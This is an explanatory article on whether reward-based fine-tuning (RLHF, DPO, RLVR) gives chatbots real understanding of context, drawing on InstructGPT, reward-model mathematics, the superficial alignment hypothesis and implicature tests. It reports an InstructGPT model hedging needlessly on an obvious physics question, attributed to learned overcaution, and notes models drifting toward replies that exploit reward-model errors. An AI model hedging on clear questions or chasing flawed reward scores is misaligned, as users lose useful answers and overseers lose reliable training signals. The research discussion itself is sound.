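# Does reward-based fine-tuning give chatbots an understanding of context?

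## What reward training, context and understanding mean

Reward-based fine-tuning is a late stage in building a chatbot. Developers take a network that already produces text, score its replies, and adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores often come from people's choices between two replies. Because people tend to prefer a reply that fits their situation, this training may teach the system to understand the conversation, or it may only teach it what sort of reply people like. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the model represents the relevant part of the context, whether it uses that representation, and whether these abilities came from reward training rather than an earlier stage.

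### How a chatbot is made

Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published how it was trained. It began as Llama 3.1 405B, a network that Meta had pretrained. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a network learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and its layers mix information from earlier tokens into that list. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. So the network already has some sensitivity to context before any reward training.

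At this point the network is a base model, and it handles conversation poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by one of Tülu 3's developers, shows how Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Given the same words, Tülu 3 named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

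Three more stages of training come between those two replies. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the network still predicts the next token, but it now trains on example prompts with good replies, about a million of them for Tülu 3. Other models, including GPT-4o, wrote most of this text. SFT also teaches the network the layout of a conversation, with special markers separating the user's messages from the assistant's.

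The next stage used about a million pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same prompt, with one reply preferred and the other rejected. Developers can train a chatbot on such pairs in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Tülu 3 used, has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

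The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on roughly 10,000 prompts. A program checks whether each answer is correct, as it can for a mathematics problem, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network to imitate one reply, token by token. Reward methods use judgements of whole replies, and also push the network away from bad ones. These judgements can depend on whether a reply suited the conversation, but only as far as the judge detected it. If the judge is a program that checks arithmetic, it gives no direct signal about what the user meant.

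### Three layers of context

Suppose a user types, "Have you seen my phone?" What a good reply looks like depends on at least three things.

One kind of context is the earlier text of the conversation. The user may have written, ten messages back, that they had just carried the shopping in from the car, or the user and the model may have been editing a screenplay in which the sentence is a line of dialogue. All of this is in the model's input, so the only question is whether the model uses it.

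Context also includes the user's knowledge and aims. The user presumably wants the phone back, so a plain "no" would answer the question without helping. A better reply might suggest ringing the phone, unless the user has already tried that. The right reply also depends on whether the user realises that the chatbot cannot see the room. Human speakers routinely adjust to such things. Keller and Eisenmann cite the psychologist Herbert Clark's observation that people tailor their words to what they believe their listeners know. A chatbot has to infer most of what the user knows and wants from what the user writes.

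The outermost layer is the situation, meaning where and when the exchange takes place and on what device. The question is a joke or a lapse if the user is typing on the missing phone, but it may be literal if the chatbot is running on glasses with a camera. A model receives little of this information unless somebody supplies it. Developers commonly include the date and time, for instance, in a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user does not see. When a chatbot gets the situation wrong, the first thing to check is whether it had the information.

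### Five accounts of understanding

Part of the disagreement over whether chatbots understand context is about what constitutes understanding and what is merely evidence of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws and ignores air friction. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

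Few people would accept that. One way to avoid that conclusion is to keep performance as the standard but test it on new cases. LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, and EQUATION does not. On this view, understanding is a reliable ability, which has roots in Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding mathematically and works out how much testing is needed to establish it.

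This account implies testing a model by varying the problem. Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known attempt by the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In the standard puzzle he used, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so falsely believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, passed the original puzzle but often missed that the character could now see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. A failure in a new case therefore shows that the model is missing something but doesn't identify what it is.

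Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for understanding inside the system. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and argue that a network can have it if its internal organisation connects the many descriptions of one thing, connects the facts about that thing, or captures the principle behind a set of facts. EQUATION does better than LOOK-UP by this standard, because it contains the relation between time and distance rather than only instances of it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and its target, and reliable prediction. To test such claims, researchers have to find the internal structure and show that it affects the system's output.

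Another tradition starts with what speakers intend. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion. Someone who says "Malik is quite tall" about a 130-centimetre five-year-old says something true, because they mean tall for a boy of that age. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so the models' output means nothing. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued that a system trained only on text can't interpret other people's intentions.

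Researchers can test part of this by keeping the words the same, changing what the speaker evidently intends, and checking whether the reply changes to match. A user who has lost their phone and a user who has just bought an expensive new one might both ask "Have you seen my phone?", but the second is inviting the model to admire it. A model that responded suitably to both users would have passed a real test, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that it meant anything by its reply.

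On a fourth account, understanding requires internal states that *refer to the world*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this requirement to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 recast John Searle's Chinese room argument as the symbol-grounding problem. A system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. At least some of the symbols have to be connected to something outside language. This connection may be called referential grounding.

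The relevant evidence here is largely historical. Chen and colleagues imagine an image classifier that outputs "class 949". On this view, the output is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. Researchers can establish such a history, but whether it is the right sort is a philosophical question. Some philosophers hold that text written by people who have encountered strawberries provides enough of a connection to them. Others insist on senses and action. One theory derives content from selection, and training would be a kind of selection.

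The most demanding account of understanding requires *conscious experience*. According to *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022), internal awareness allows a being to attach meaning to symbols. Testing for understanding would then mean detecting that awareness, but Chen and colleagues point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. Behaviour can't serve as the test, because the 2022 paper grants that the behaviour of AI systems can be explained without assuming this inner understanding. Experiments on chatbots therefore provide evidence mainly about ability and internal structure. They provide only partial evidence about intentions and reference, and currently none about consciousness.

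### Representing information and using it

Looking inside a network has a trap of its own, because information can be present there without affecting what the network writes.

The phone conversation could have two versions, one where the user mentions having had the phone in the car and one where they mention the kitchen. Over many such conversations, a researcher can record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes the text, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the location from them. If the probe succeeds on new conversations, the activations contain information about the location.

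A probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this kind of research, warns that a complicated probe may compute the answer itself from partial information, and that a flexible enough mapping can find the desired structure even in a network with random weights. Researchers therefore do better with simple probes, and they compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Even a probe that passes these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes can detect, with high accuracy, properties that a model does not need for its task.

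To show that the network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes, which is called a causal intervention. One way is to erase the direction in the activations that the probe reads. If the chatbot's suggestions about the phone get worse, the network was relying on that direction, assuming the erasure removed nothing else. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because the network may also store the same information elsewhere. Another way is to copy the relevant activations from the "car" conversation into the "kitchen" one. If the reply now tells the user to look in the car, the copied activations carry information that the network uses.

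Researchers can also amplify a representation. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study of Claude 3 Sonnet by its developer, Anthropic. The researchers found a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affected the model's output and was not just correlated with it. But such interventions can disturb several things at once, so they are better evidence that a representation has influence than of how the mechanism works.

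Probes can be informative even when interventions have no selective effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but neither that nor a broader intervention had a selective effect in BAGEL, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general capacity.

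### Before and after

Even if a finished chatbot handles the phone question well, and an intervention confirms that it uses what the user said about the car, reward training may have contributed nothing to that ability. Comparing Tülu 3 with the Llama base model measures the combined effect of a million SFT examples, the conversation layout, the preference pairs and the mathematics problems. It also includes other companies' reward training, because GPT-4o, which supplied some of the SFT replies, had been through reward training itself. The same problem arises with OLMoE, a small model from the same institute. Lambert reports that a second version, which changed only the stages after pretraining, raised its average benchmark score from 35 to 48. Those stages evidently matter a good deal, but we can't tell from the score which of them caused the gain.

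Answering the question requires comparing a model saved just before the reward stage with the same model saved just after it, using the same prompts in the same format. A forked-run experiment, as Barez and colleagues call it, is better still: researchers start several continuations from one saved copy and vary a single factor. One continuation might receive reward training while another receives more SFT on the same prompts. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows whether a difference is due to chance. These comparisons are harder for models such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that went through reward training both before and after a large round of SFT, so it has no single "before" version.

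Even a clean difference between the models before and after reward training would not settle whether the training created an ability or brought out one that the base model already had but seldom showed. The paper *LIMA* proposed that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later stages mostly teach them which format to use. The amounts of computation make this plausible at first sight. The reward training of DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath. Lambert disagrees, citing base models that learned from rewards on mathematics problems to write out long chains of reasoning, and then scored higher on a range of reasoning tests. Whichever view is right, a fair comparison should give the earlier model some help, such as a few worked examples in its prompt. If it then does as well as the later model,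 reward training has mostly made an existing ability easier to reach.

Training also shifts how a network lays out its information internally, so a probe fitted to the earlier copy tends to do worse on the later one even if no information has been lost. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn that a feature that seems new after fine-tuning may be an old one that now points in a different direction. Researchers need to fit a separate probe to each copy, and repeat the interventions on both, before they can say that reward training added something to the network.

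## InstructGPT: how human preferences reshape a model's replies

InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The standard recipe for RLHF comes from the paper that introduced these models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). Researchers had earlier used human preferences to train simulated robots and programs that summarise text. OpenAI applied the method to almost anything its customers might type. Its stated aim was to make a model act on the user's intention.

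### The people and the data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how closely their rankings of replies agreed with the researchers' rankings. Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia.

The study used three datasets. For SFT, the contractors wrote example replies to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked replies to 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers. For reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels.

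To rank the replies to a prompt, a contractor first scored the quality of each one separately from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it had failed to follow the instruction. The contractor then sorted all the replies from best to worst, with ties allowed.

Some of the context entered the data because OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Its guidelines for the final evaluations listed "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of helpfulness. But the contractors were not the users and couldn't see where a reply would be used, so they had to guess the user's intention from the text alone. Two contractors agreed on which reply was better about 73% of the time.

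Contractors preferred replies from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

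These figures combine the effects of SFT and reward training. A better comparison for the reward stage is with a 175-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT only. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to that model's 73% of the time, so reward training did make the replies more appealing to them. It is harder to say whether it improved the model's grasp of context, because the model was trained to get the contractors' approval and the test measured that same approval.

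Other measurements from the study bear more directly on whether the model understands context, and they conflict. On tasks where the reply should use only the text in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But reward training lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, two tests in which a model answers questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues made the drop smaller by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reward stage, though InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 on both tests. Evidently, people can come to like a model's replies more while the model gets worse at answering questions about a text.

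### From rankings to a reward

A ranking of four replies contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair records which of two replies to a prompt a person preferred. The reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters, learned from these pairs. It took a prompt x and a reply y and output a single number, the reward r(x, y).

The training assumed the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. In this model the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

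P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's is higher by 2, it is 88%. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −log P(preferred reply beats rejected reply), averaged over the pairs

With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if they chose B. Training therefore widens the gap when the person chose the higher-scoring reply, and shrinks or reverses it when they didn't. In a test that divided the contractors into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by people whose rankings they had trained on, and 70% of choices by other people. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate.

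### From a reward to a new model

In the reinforcement learning stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the SFT model to raise the scores the reward model gave its replies. Each round ended after one reply, so the reward did not depend on how the conversation might have continued.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot that pursues its scores without restraint will drift towards replies that exploit them. The training objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, here the SFT model:

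objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have changed from the old model's. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over replies that the new model writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed. β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalizes this change. InstructGPT's full objective also had a term for the pretraining updates, which the simpler version leaves out.

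This objective has an exact best solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the total of these products for the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. No model can score higher on the objective than the one in the formula, because any candidate model's score can be rewritten as β × log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the candidate and the formula's model. Z(x) doesn't depend on the candidate, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the score is highest when the candidate matches the formula exactly.

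Suppose a user types "Have you seen my phone?" and the SFT model can give only two replies, the literal "No" with probability 0.8 and the more helpful "No, but have you tried ringing it?" with probability 0.2. The reward model scores the literal reply 0 and the helpful one 2. With β at 1, the literal reply keeps its weight of 0.8, and the helpful one's weight becomes 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. Dividing by the total of 2.28 gives the helpful reply a probability of about 0.65. Lowering β to 0.5 halves the penalty for departing from the SFT model, so the factor becomes exp(4) and the helpful reply's probability rises to about 0.93.

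At β = 1, the best model still gives the worse reply a third of the time because the penalty for always giving the helpful one would outweigh the extra reward. A model that always gave the helpful reply would get a reward of 2 and incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The unchanged model scores slightly higher, at 0.40, and the best model scores 0.82. InstructGPT's β was only 0.02, at which a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds of the helpful reply by exp(100). The formula describes an ideal end point, and a real training run stops short of it.

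DPO rearranges the same formula to write the reward in terms of the new and old probabilities. Z(x) is hard to calculate because it adds up a term for every possible reply, but it is the same for both replies in a pair, so it cancels when they are compared. Developers can then fit the chatbot directly to people's choices.

### What comparisons can teach about context

The cancellation also limits what a model can learn about context. If the reward includes an extra quantity that depends on the prompt but not on the reply, such as ten points whenever the user sounds upset, both replies to an upset user gain ten points. The difference between them stays the same, so the addition can't be inferred from people's choices. It doesn't change the ideal model either, because it multiplies every reply's weight by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. Rafailov and colleagues state both results as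 lemmas. Because comparisons don't determine a zero point for the rewards, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and they set it so that the contractors' own replies averaged 0.

A feature of the context can therefore shape this training only if it changes which reply people prefer, or how strongly. For example, a user who has lost a phone needs a different reply from one who has just bought one. A reward model must distinguish the two cases to predict people's choices in both, so training on comparisons can, in principle, make a network sensitive to what the user means. But if people prefer the same reply just as strongly whether or not the user is upset, the comparisons don't train the network to detect the user's mood, though it may still do so because of its pretraining.

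The contractors also have to notice the feature. Even if they do, a reward model may rely on a simpler cue, such as length. If contractors usually prefer the longer reply, the model can predict many of their choices without taking the situation into account.

### Is the change only one of style?

The formula also implies that a reply with probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The ideal model only redistributes probability among replies that the old model could already give. In theory this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability. The limit is stricter in practice, because in reinforcement learning the model is scored on replies it writes itself, and a good reply that never turns up is never rewarded. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training that reshapes behaviour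 already within reach from training that makes hard-to-reach behaviour reachable. The paper describes reinforcement learning as often doing the former, but able to do the latter with strong guidance.

A stronger proposal is that later training mostly teaches a format. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for it. The paper describes a model, also called LIMA, made by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, mostly from question-and-answer forums and the researchers' own writing, with no reward stage. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's reply at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. LIMA could also hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples was one, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much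 better at this. Apparently the base model already had much of what it needed to use earlier turns.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-chat, which had been through SFT and RLHF, with the Llama 2 base model. They had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts and checked at each token what the base model would have written next. Llama-2-chat's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The models differed most on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and mostly agreed where the answers stated facts. When the researchers gave base models a prompt containing instructions and three examples in the style of an assistant, the base models matched or beat some fine-tuned models on the paper's tests.

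This is good evidence that base models already contain much of the information in chatbots' replies. It is weaker evidence that the changes are superficial, because at each point the base model was continuing text that the tuned model had already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", it only had to continue an answer already under way. A few different words early in a reply can determine whether the reply contains an answer at all.

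The measure of success also matters. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's on 84% of the problems. A judge can evidently prefer mostly wrong answers because of their style. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting mistakes stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more. Because they used only SFT, their results count against the general claim about style but don't show what rewards contribute.

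Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a 2025 paper, counts a change as superficial if it can be made by adjusting only the network's output layer. Such changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but left a gap in mathematics and in answering questions truthfully. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that there is no reason to restrict superficial changes to the output layer. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that makes a model reach a given score, where the program can include training examples, extra weights or a prompt.

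By that measure, a base model can be close to an ability it rarely shows. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics. For a smaller Olmo 3 base model, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best score. After that model's full later training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The later training had included problems from the same source, which may explain some of the change. But on this evidence, fine-tuning can be superficial, in that it adds little information, and still greatly change what a user gets.

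Lambert makes a similar point by comparing a base model to a racing car's chassis, from which a team can get much more speed over a season. Lambert now thinks the comparison probably holds only for lighter fine-tuning, since reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the computation used to train leading models.

Preference training can also sometimes change mostly style. In the appendix *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3, one saved after SFT and the other after DPO, answer "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The replies contain similar information, but the DPO version is longer and has numbered lists and headings. Lambert argues that these differences matter because presentation affects what people learn from an answer. That seems right, but presentation shows a grasp of context only if it varies with the user. A model that gives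 a beginner and an expert the same headings has learned a general preference.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The literal and helpful replies about the phone differ in more than style, so a model could become much better at responding to what people mean even if training only changes how likely it is to give each reply. RLVR on mathematics and physics provides the clearest evidence on whether a model can also learn to give replies it couldn't give before.

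Researchers often compare a model's success on one try with the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that reward-trained models do better on one try, but the models they started from overtake them when both get hundreds of tries. The starting models could already solve nearly all the same problems, but did so less often.

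Yang compared 20 reward-trained models with their starting models, which had already learned to reason at length, and gave each model eight tries per problem. When answer length was tightly limited, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. When the starting model had enough space to finish, the gain came mainly from answering correctly more often. Problems that became solvable only after reward training added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent gains held up when checked.

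*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly answered 29 school mathematics problems it had previously got wrong, but the base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

But making good answers more frequent can involve more than concentrating a model's output on the answers it was already most likely to give. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where reinforcement learning had raised a model's success rate on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sampling from the base model in a way that favoured its most likely answers brought no consistent improvement. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' most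 likely next tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%.

The base model reached 13.2% just by being made to begin with "Alright", the reward-trained model's usual opening. The later substitutions contributed more, and made the answers nearly twice as long as the base model's own. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. The small number of changed words that Lin and colleagues observed is therefore a poor measure of how much has changed, because a few choices can change everything the base model writes afterwards.

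Some evidence suggests that training can expand what a model is able to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, has a teacher help with them, and then uses rewards to consolidate what the model learned. The method improved success both on a single try and within 256 tries. However, the teacher supplied the new reasoning, so this doesn't show that rewards alone could have produced it. Other researchers have reported that very long reward training also expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tested one model trained this way, ProRL v2, on physics problems at the length limit used in its training, and found that the whole gain came from finishing answers within that limit.

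On balance, these experiments suggest that rewards mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. The models were far smaller than the leading chatbots, and none of the experiments tested conversation. Still, a base model is probably much more likely to produce a suitable reply to an everyday remark by chance than the answer to a competition problem, so reweighting may be most of what a chatbot needs. If understanding is a reliable ability, raising the helpful reply about the phone from 0.2 to 0.93 could be a real gain in understanding, provided that the model does as well with new cases. The same rise might involve no gain if understanding depends on how the network is organised inside.

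### Why a reward on one prompt affects others

The formula for the ideal model treats every prompt separately. A system that stored its replies in a table could follow it exactly, changing its answer to "Have you seen my phone?" and nothing else. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that changes one reply usually changes others too.

As a toy example, suppose the network has an internal feature h that measures how strongly a question resembles an indirect request, and that the log-odds of the helpful reply over the literal one are b + w × h. The phone question has h = 1, and its helpful reply starts at a probability of 0.2. Training on that question raises w by 2, which raises the probability to 0.65. "Is there any coffee left?" has h = 0.5 and the same starting probability, so the probability of its helpful reply rises to 0.40, even though training never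 rewarded that reply. The probabilities for a question with h = 0 don't change. How well the training generalises depends on what the feature responds to, and the network will often have learned that feature in pretraining.

InstructGPT showed some signs of understanding context. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, but it could often follow instructions in other languages. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story. The researchers chose such examples by hand and didn't measure how common they were. Supervised fine-tuning also changes shared weights, so this ability can't be attributed to the reward stage alone.

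The same mechanism can spread a bad habit. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the contractors, whose instructions encouraged them to reward humility, favoured replies that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. The model had extended caution that suits uncertain questions to one with an obvious answer.

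*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses this kind of trade-off mathematically. It models a network as choosing among strategies with probabilities that don't depend on the prompt. If strategy j has probability w(j) and solves prompt x with probability q(x, j), the chance of success on x is the sum of w(j) × q(x, j) over all strategies. The paper proves that once the strategies have specialised in different prompts, any update that raises average success on one try must lower success on some prompt. For example, inferring what a user means beyond the literal words would help the user who has lost a phone but annoy a lawyer who wants to know exactly what a clause says. A real network can avoid the trade-off by choosing its strategy according to the prompt, but only if it can tell the two users apart.

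## Implied meaning: tests before and after tuning

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. Suppose Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Juan has only described his plans, but Esther will understand that he isn't coming. She assumes that he is answering her question, and she knows without being told that someone working on Friday night can't be at a party. If Esther had asked whether Juan would be busy on Friday, the same reply would have meant yes.

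Implicatures make a good small test of whether a model uses context. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) built a test from exchanges that depend on implicature, and a later revision extended it to GPT-4. In their first example, a user asks, "Have you seen my phone?" and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 replies, "Yes, I have seen your phone." A person would more likely have said where it was.

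### Choosing between yes and no

Ruis and colleagues took 718 short exchanges from an existing dataset in which the reply implies yes or no. They tested models on 600 of these and kept the other 118 to use as worked examples. They wrote each test exchange as a sentence with two possible endings. For the party invitation, Juan's reply "means no" in one version and "means yes" in the other.

A model got the item right if it gave the sensible version a higher probability than the other one:

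P(exchange + "no") > P(exchange + "yes")

The exchange is the same on both sides, so its probability cancels, and the result depends only on which of the two words the model rates as more likely to come next. A model that gives "no" a 2% chance and "yes" a 1% chance passes, even though it would probably have written something else. The words "which means" also make the test easier by signalling that there is a further meaning to find. The test therefore measures whether a model favours the right interpretation when given two, not whether it would infer during a conversation that Juan had declined.

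The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over six wordings of the prompt. Guessing would give 50%. Twenty people also took the test, five per item, and averaged 86.2%. Some of their mistakes came from exchanges with more than one reasonable reading, so even a very good reader wouldn't score 100%.

Without worked examples, base models did only slightly better than guessing. Their scores ranged from 51.3% for GPT-2 to 61.0% for Meta's OPT-13B, with GPT-3 at 57.7%. Fine-tuning on conversations did not help BlenderBot, which scored 53.4%. But OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models scored just over 70%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%.

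Ruis and colleagues credited a kind of instruction tuning in which every training example comes with its own instruction. They pointed to a model that the company Cohere had tuned this way. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 75.4% and its base model scored 65.1%.

But the tuned Cohere model had scored only 60.2% without examples, and a single example raised its score to 72.8%. One example can hardly have taught it to interpret implicatures. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the examples mainly clarified the format, so they repeated the experiment with their "yes" and "no" labels randomized. Accuracy didn't fall for either this model or OpenAI's text-davinci-001.

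A fair comparison gives base models the same prompt examples as fine-tuned ones. With five examples, GPT-3 rose from 57.7% to 68.7%, while text-davinci-001, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, rose only from 72.3% to 74.5%. The gap between them shrank from 14.6 points to 5.8, so more than half of the apparent gain from fine-tuning could also be achieved by adding a few lines to the prompt.

### What reinforcement learning added

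These comparisons don't separate the effect of rewards from that of the rest of fine-tuning. Comparing two of OpenAI's models comes closer, because the company's "Model index for researchers", reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), describes how it trained each one. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on replies written by people and on model-written replies that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003 it used reinforcement learning with a reward model, as it had for InstructGPT. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002.

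Ruis and colleagues tested both models in three ways. In the third, they gave each model five worked examples with a few sentences of reasoning before each answer, and the model wrote its own reasoning before answering.

| Model | Fine-tuning | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 70.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
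| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 | Details unpublished | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |

In the first two tests, reinforcement learning made no visible difference. On 600 items, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gaps of 0.6 and 0.1 points are too small to distinguish from chance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, similarly described text-davinci-003 in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* as a model that "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model.

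If the 3.5-point gap in the third test is real, reinforcement learning didn't improve the model's immediate answers about what Juan meant, but it did improve the answers the model worked out in writing. Still, this is one pair of models, and their training data, which OpenAI didn't publish, may also have differed.

Treating text-davinci-002 as the model without rewards is also a problem. Some of its training replies were chosen because people had given them top marks. Imitating only the best-rated replies is a simple way to make highly rated replies more likely, which is also the purpose of reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human approval. It gives little reason to think that reinforcement learning, the more elaborate of the two, is better for interpreting short exchanges, but it can't show that approval contributes nothing.

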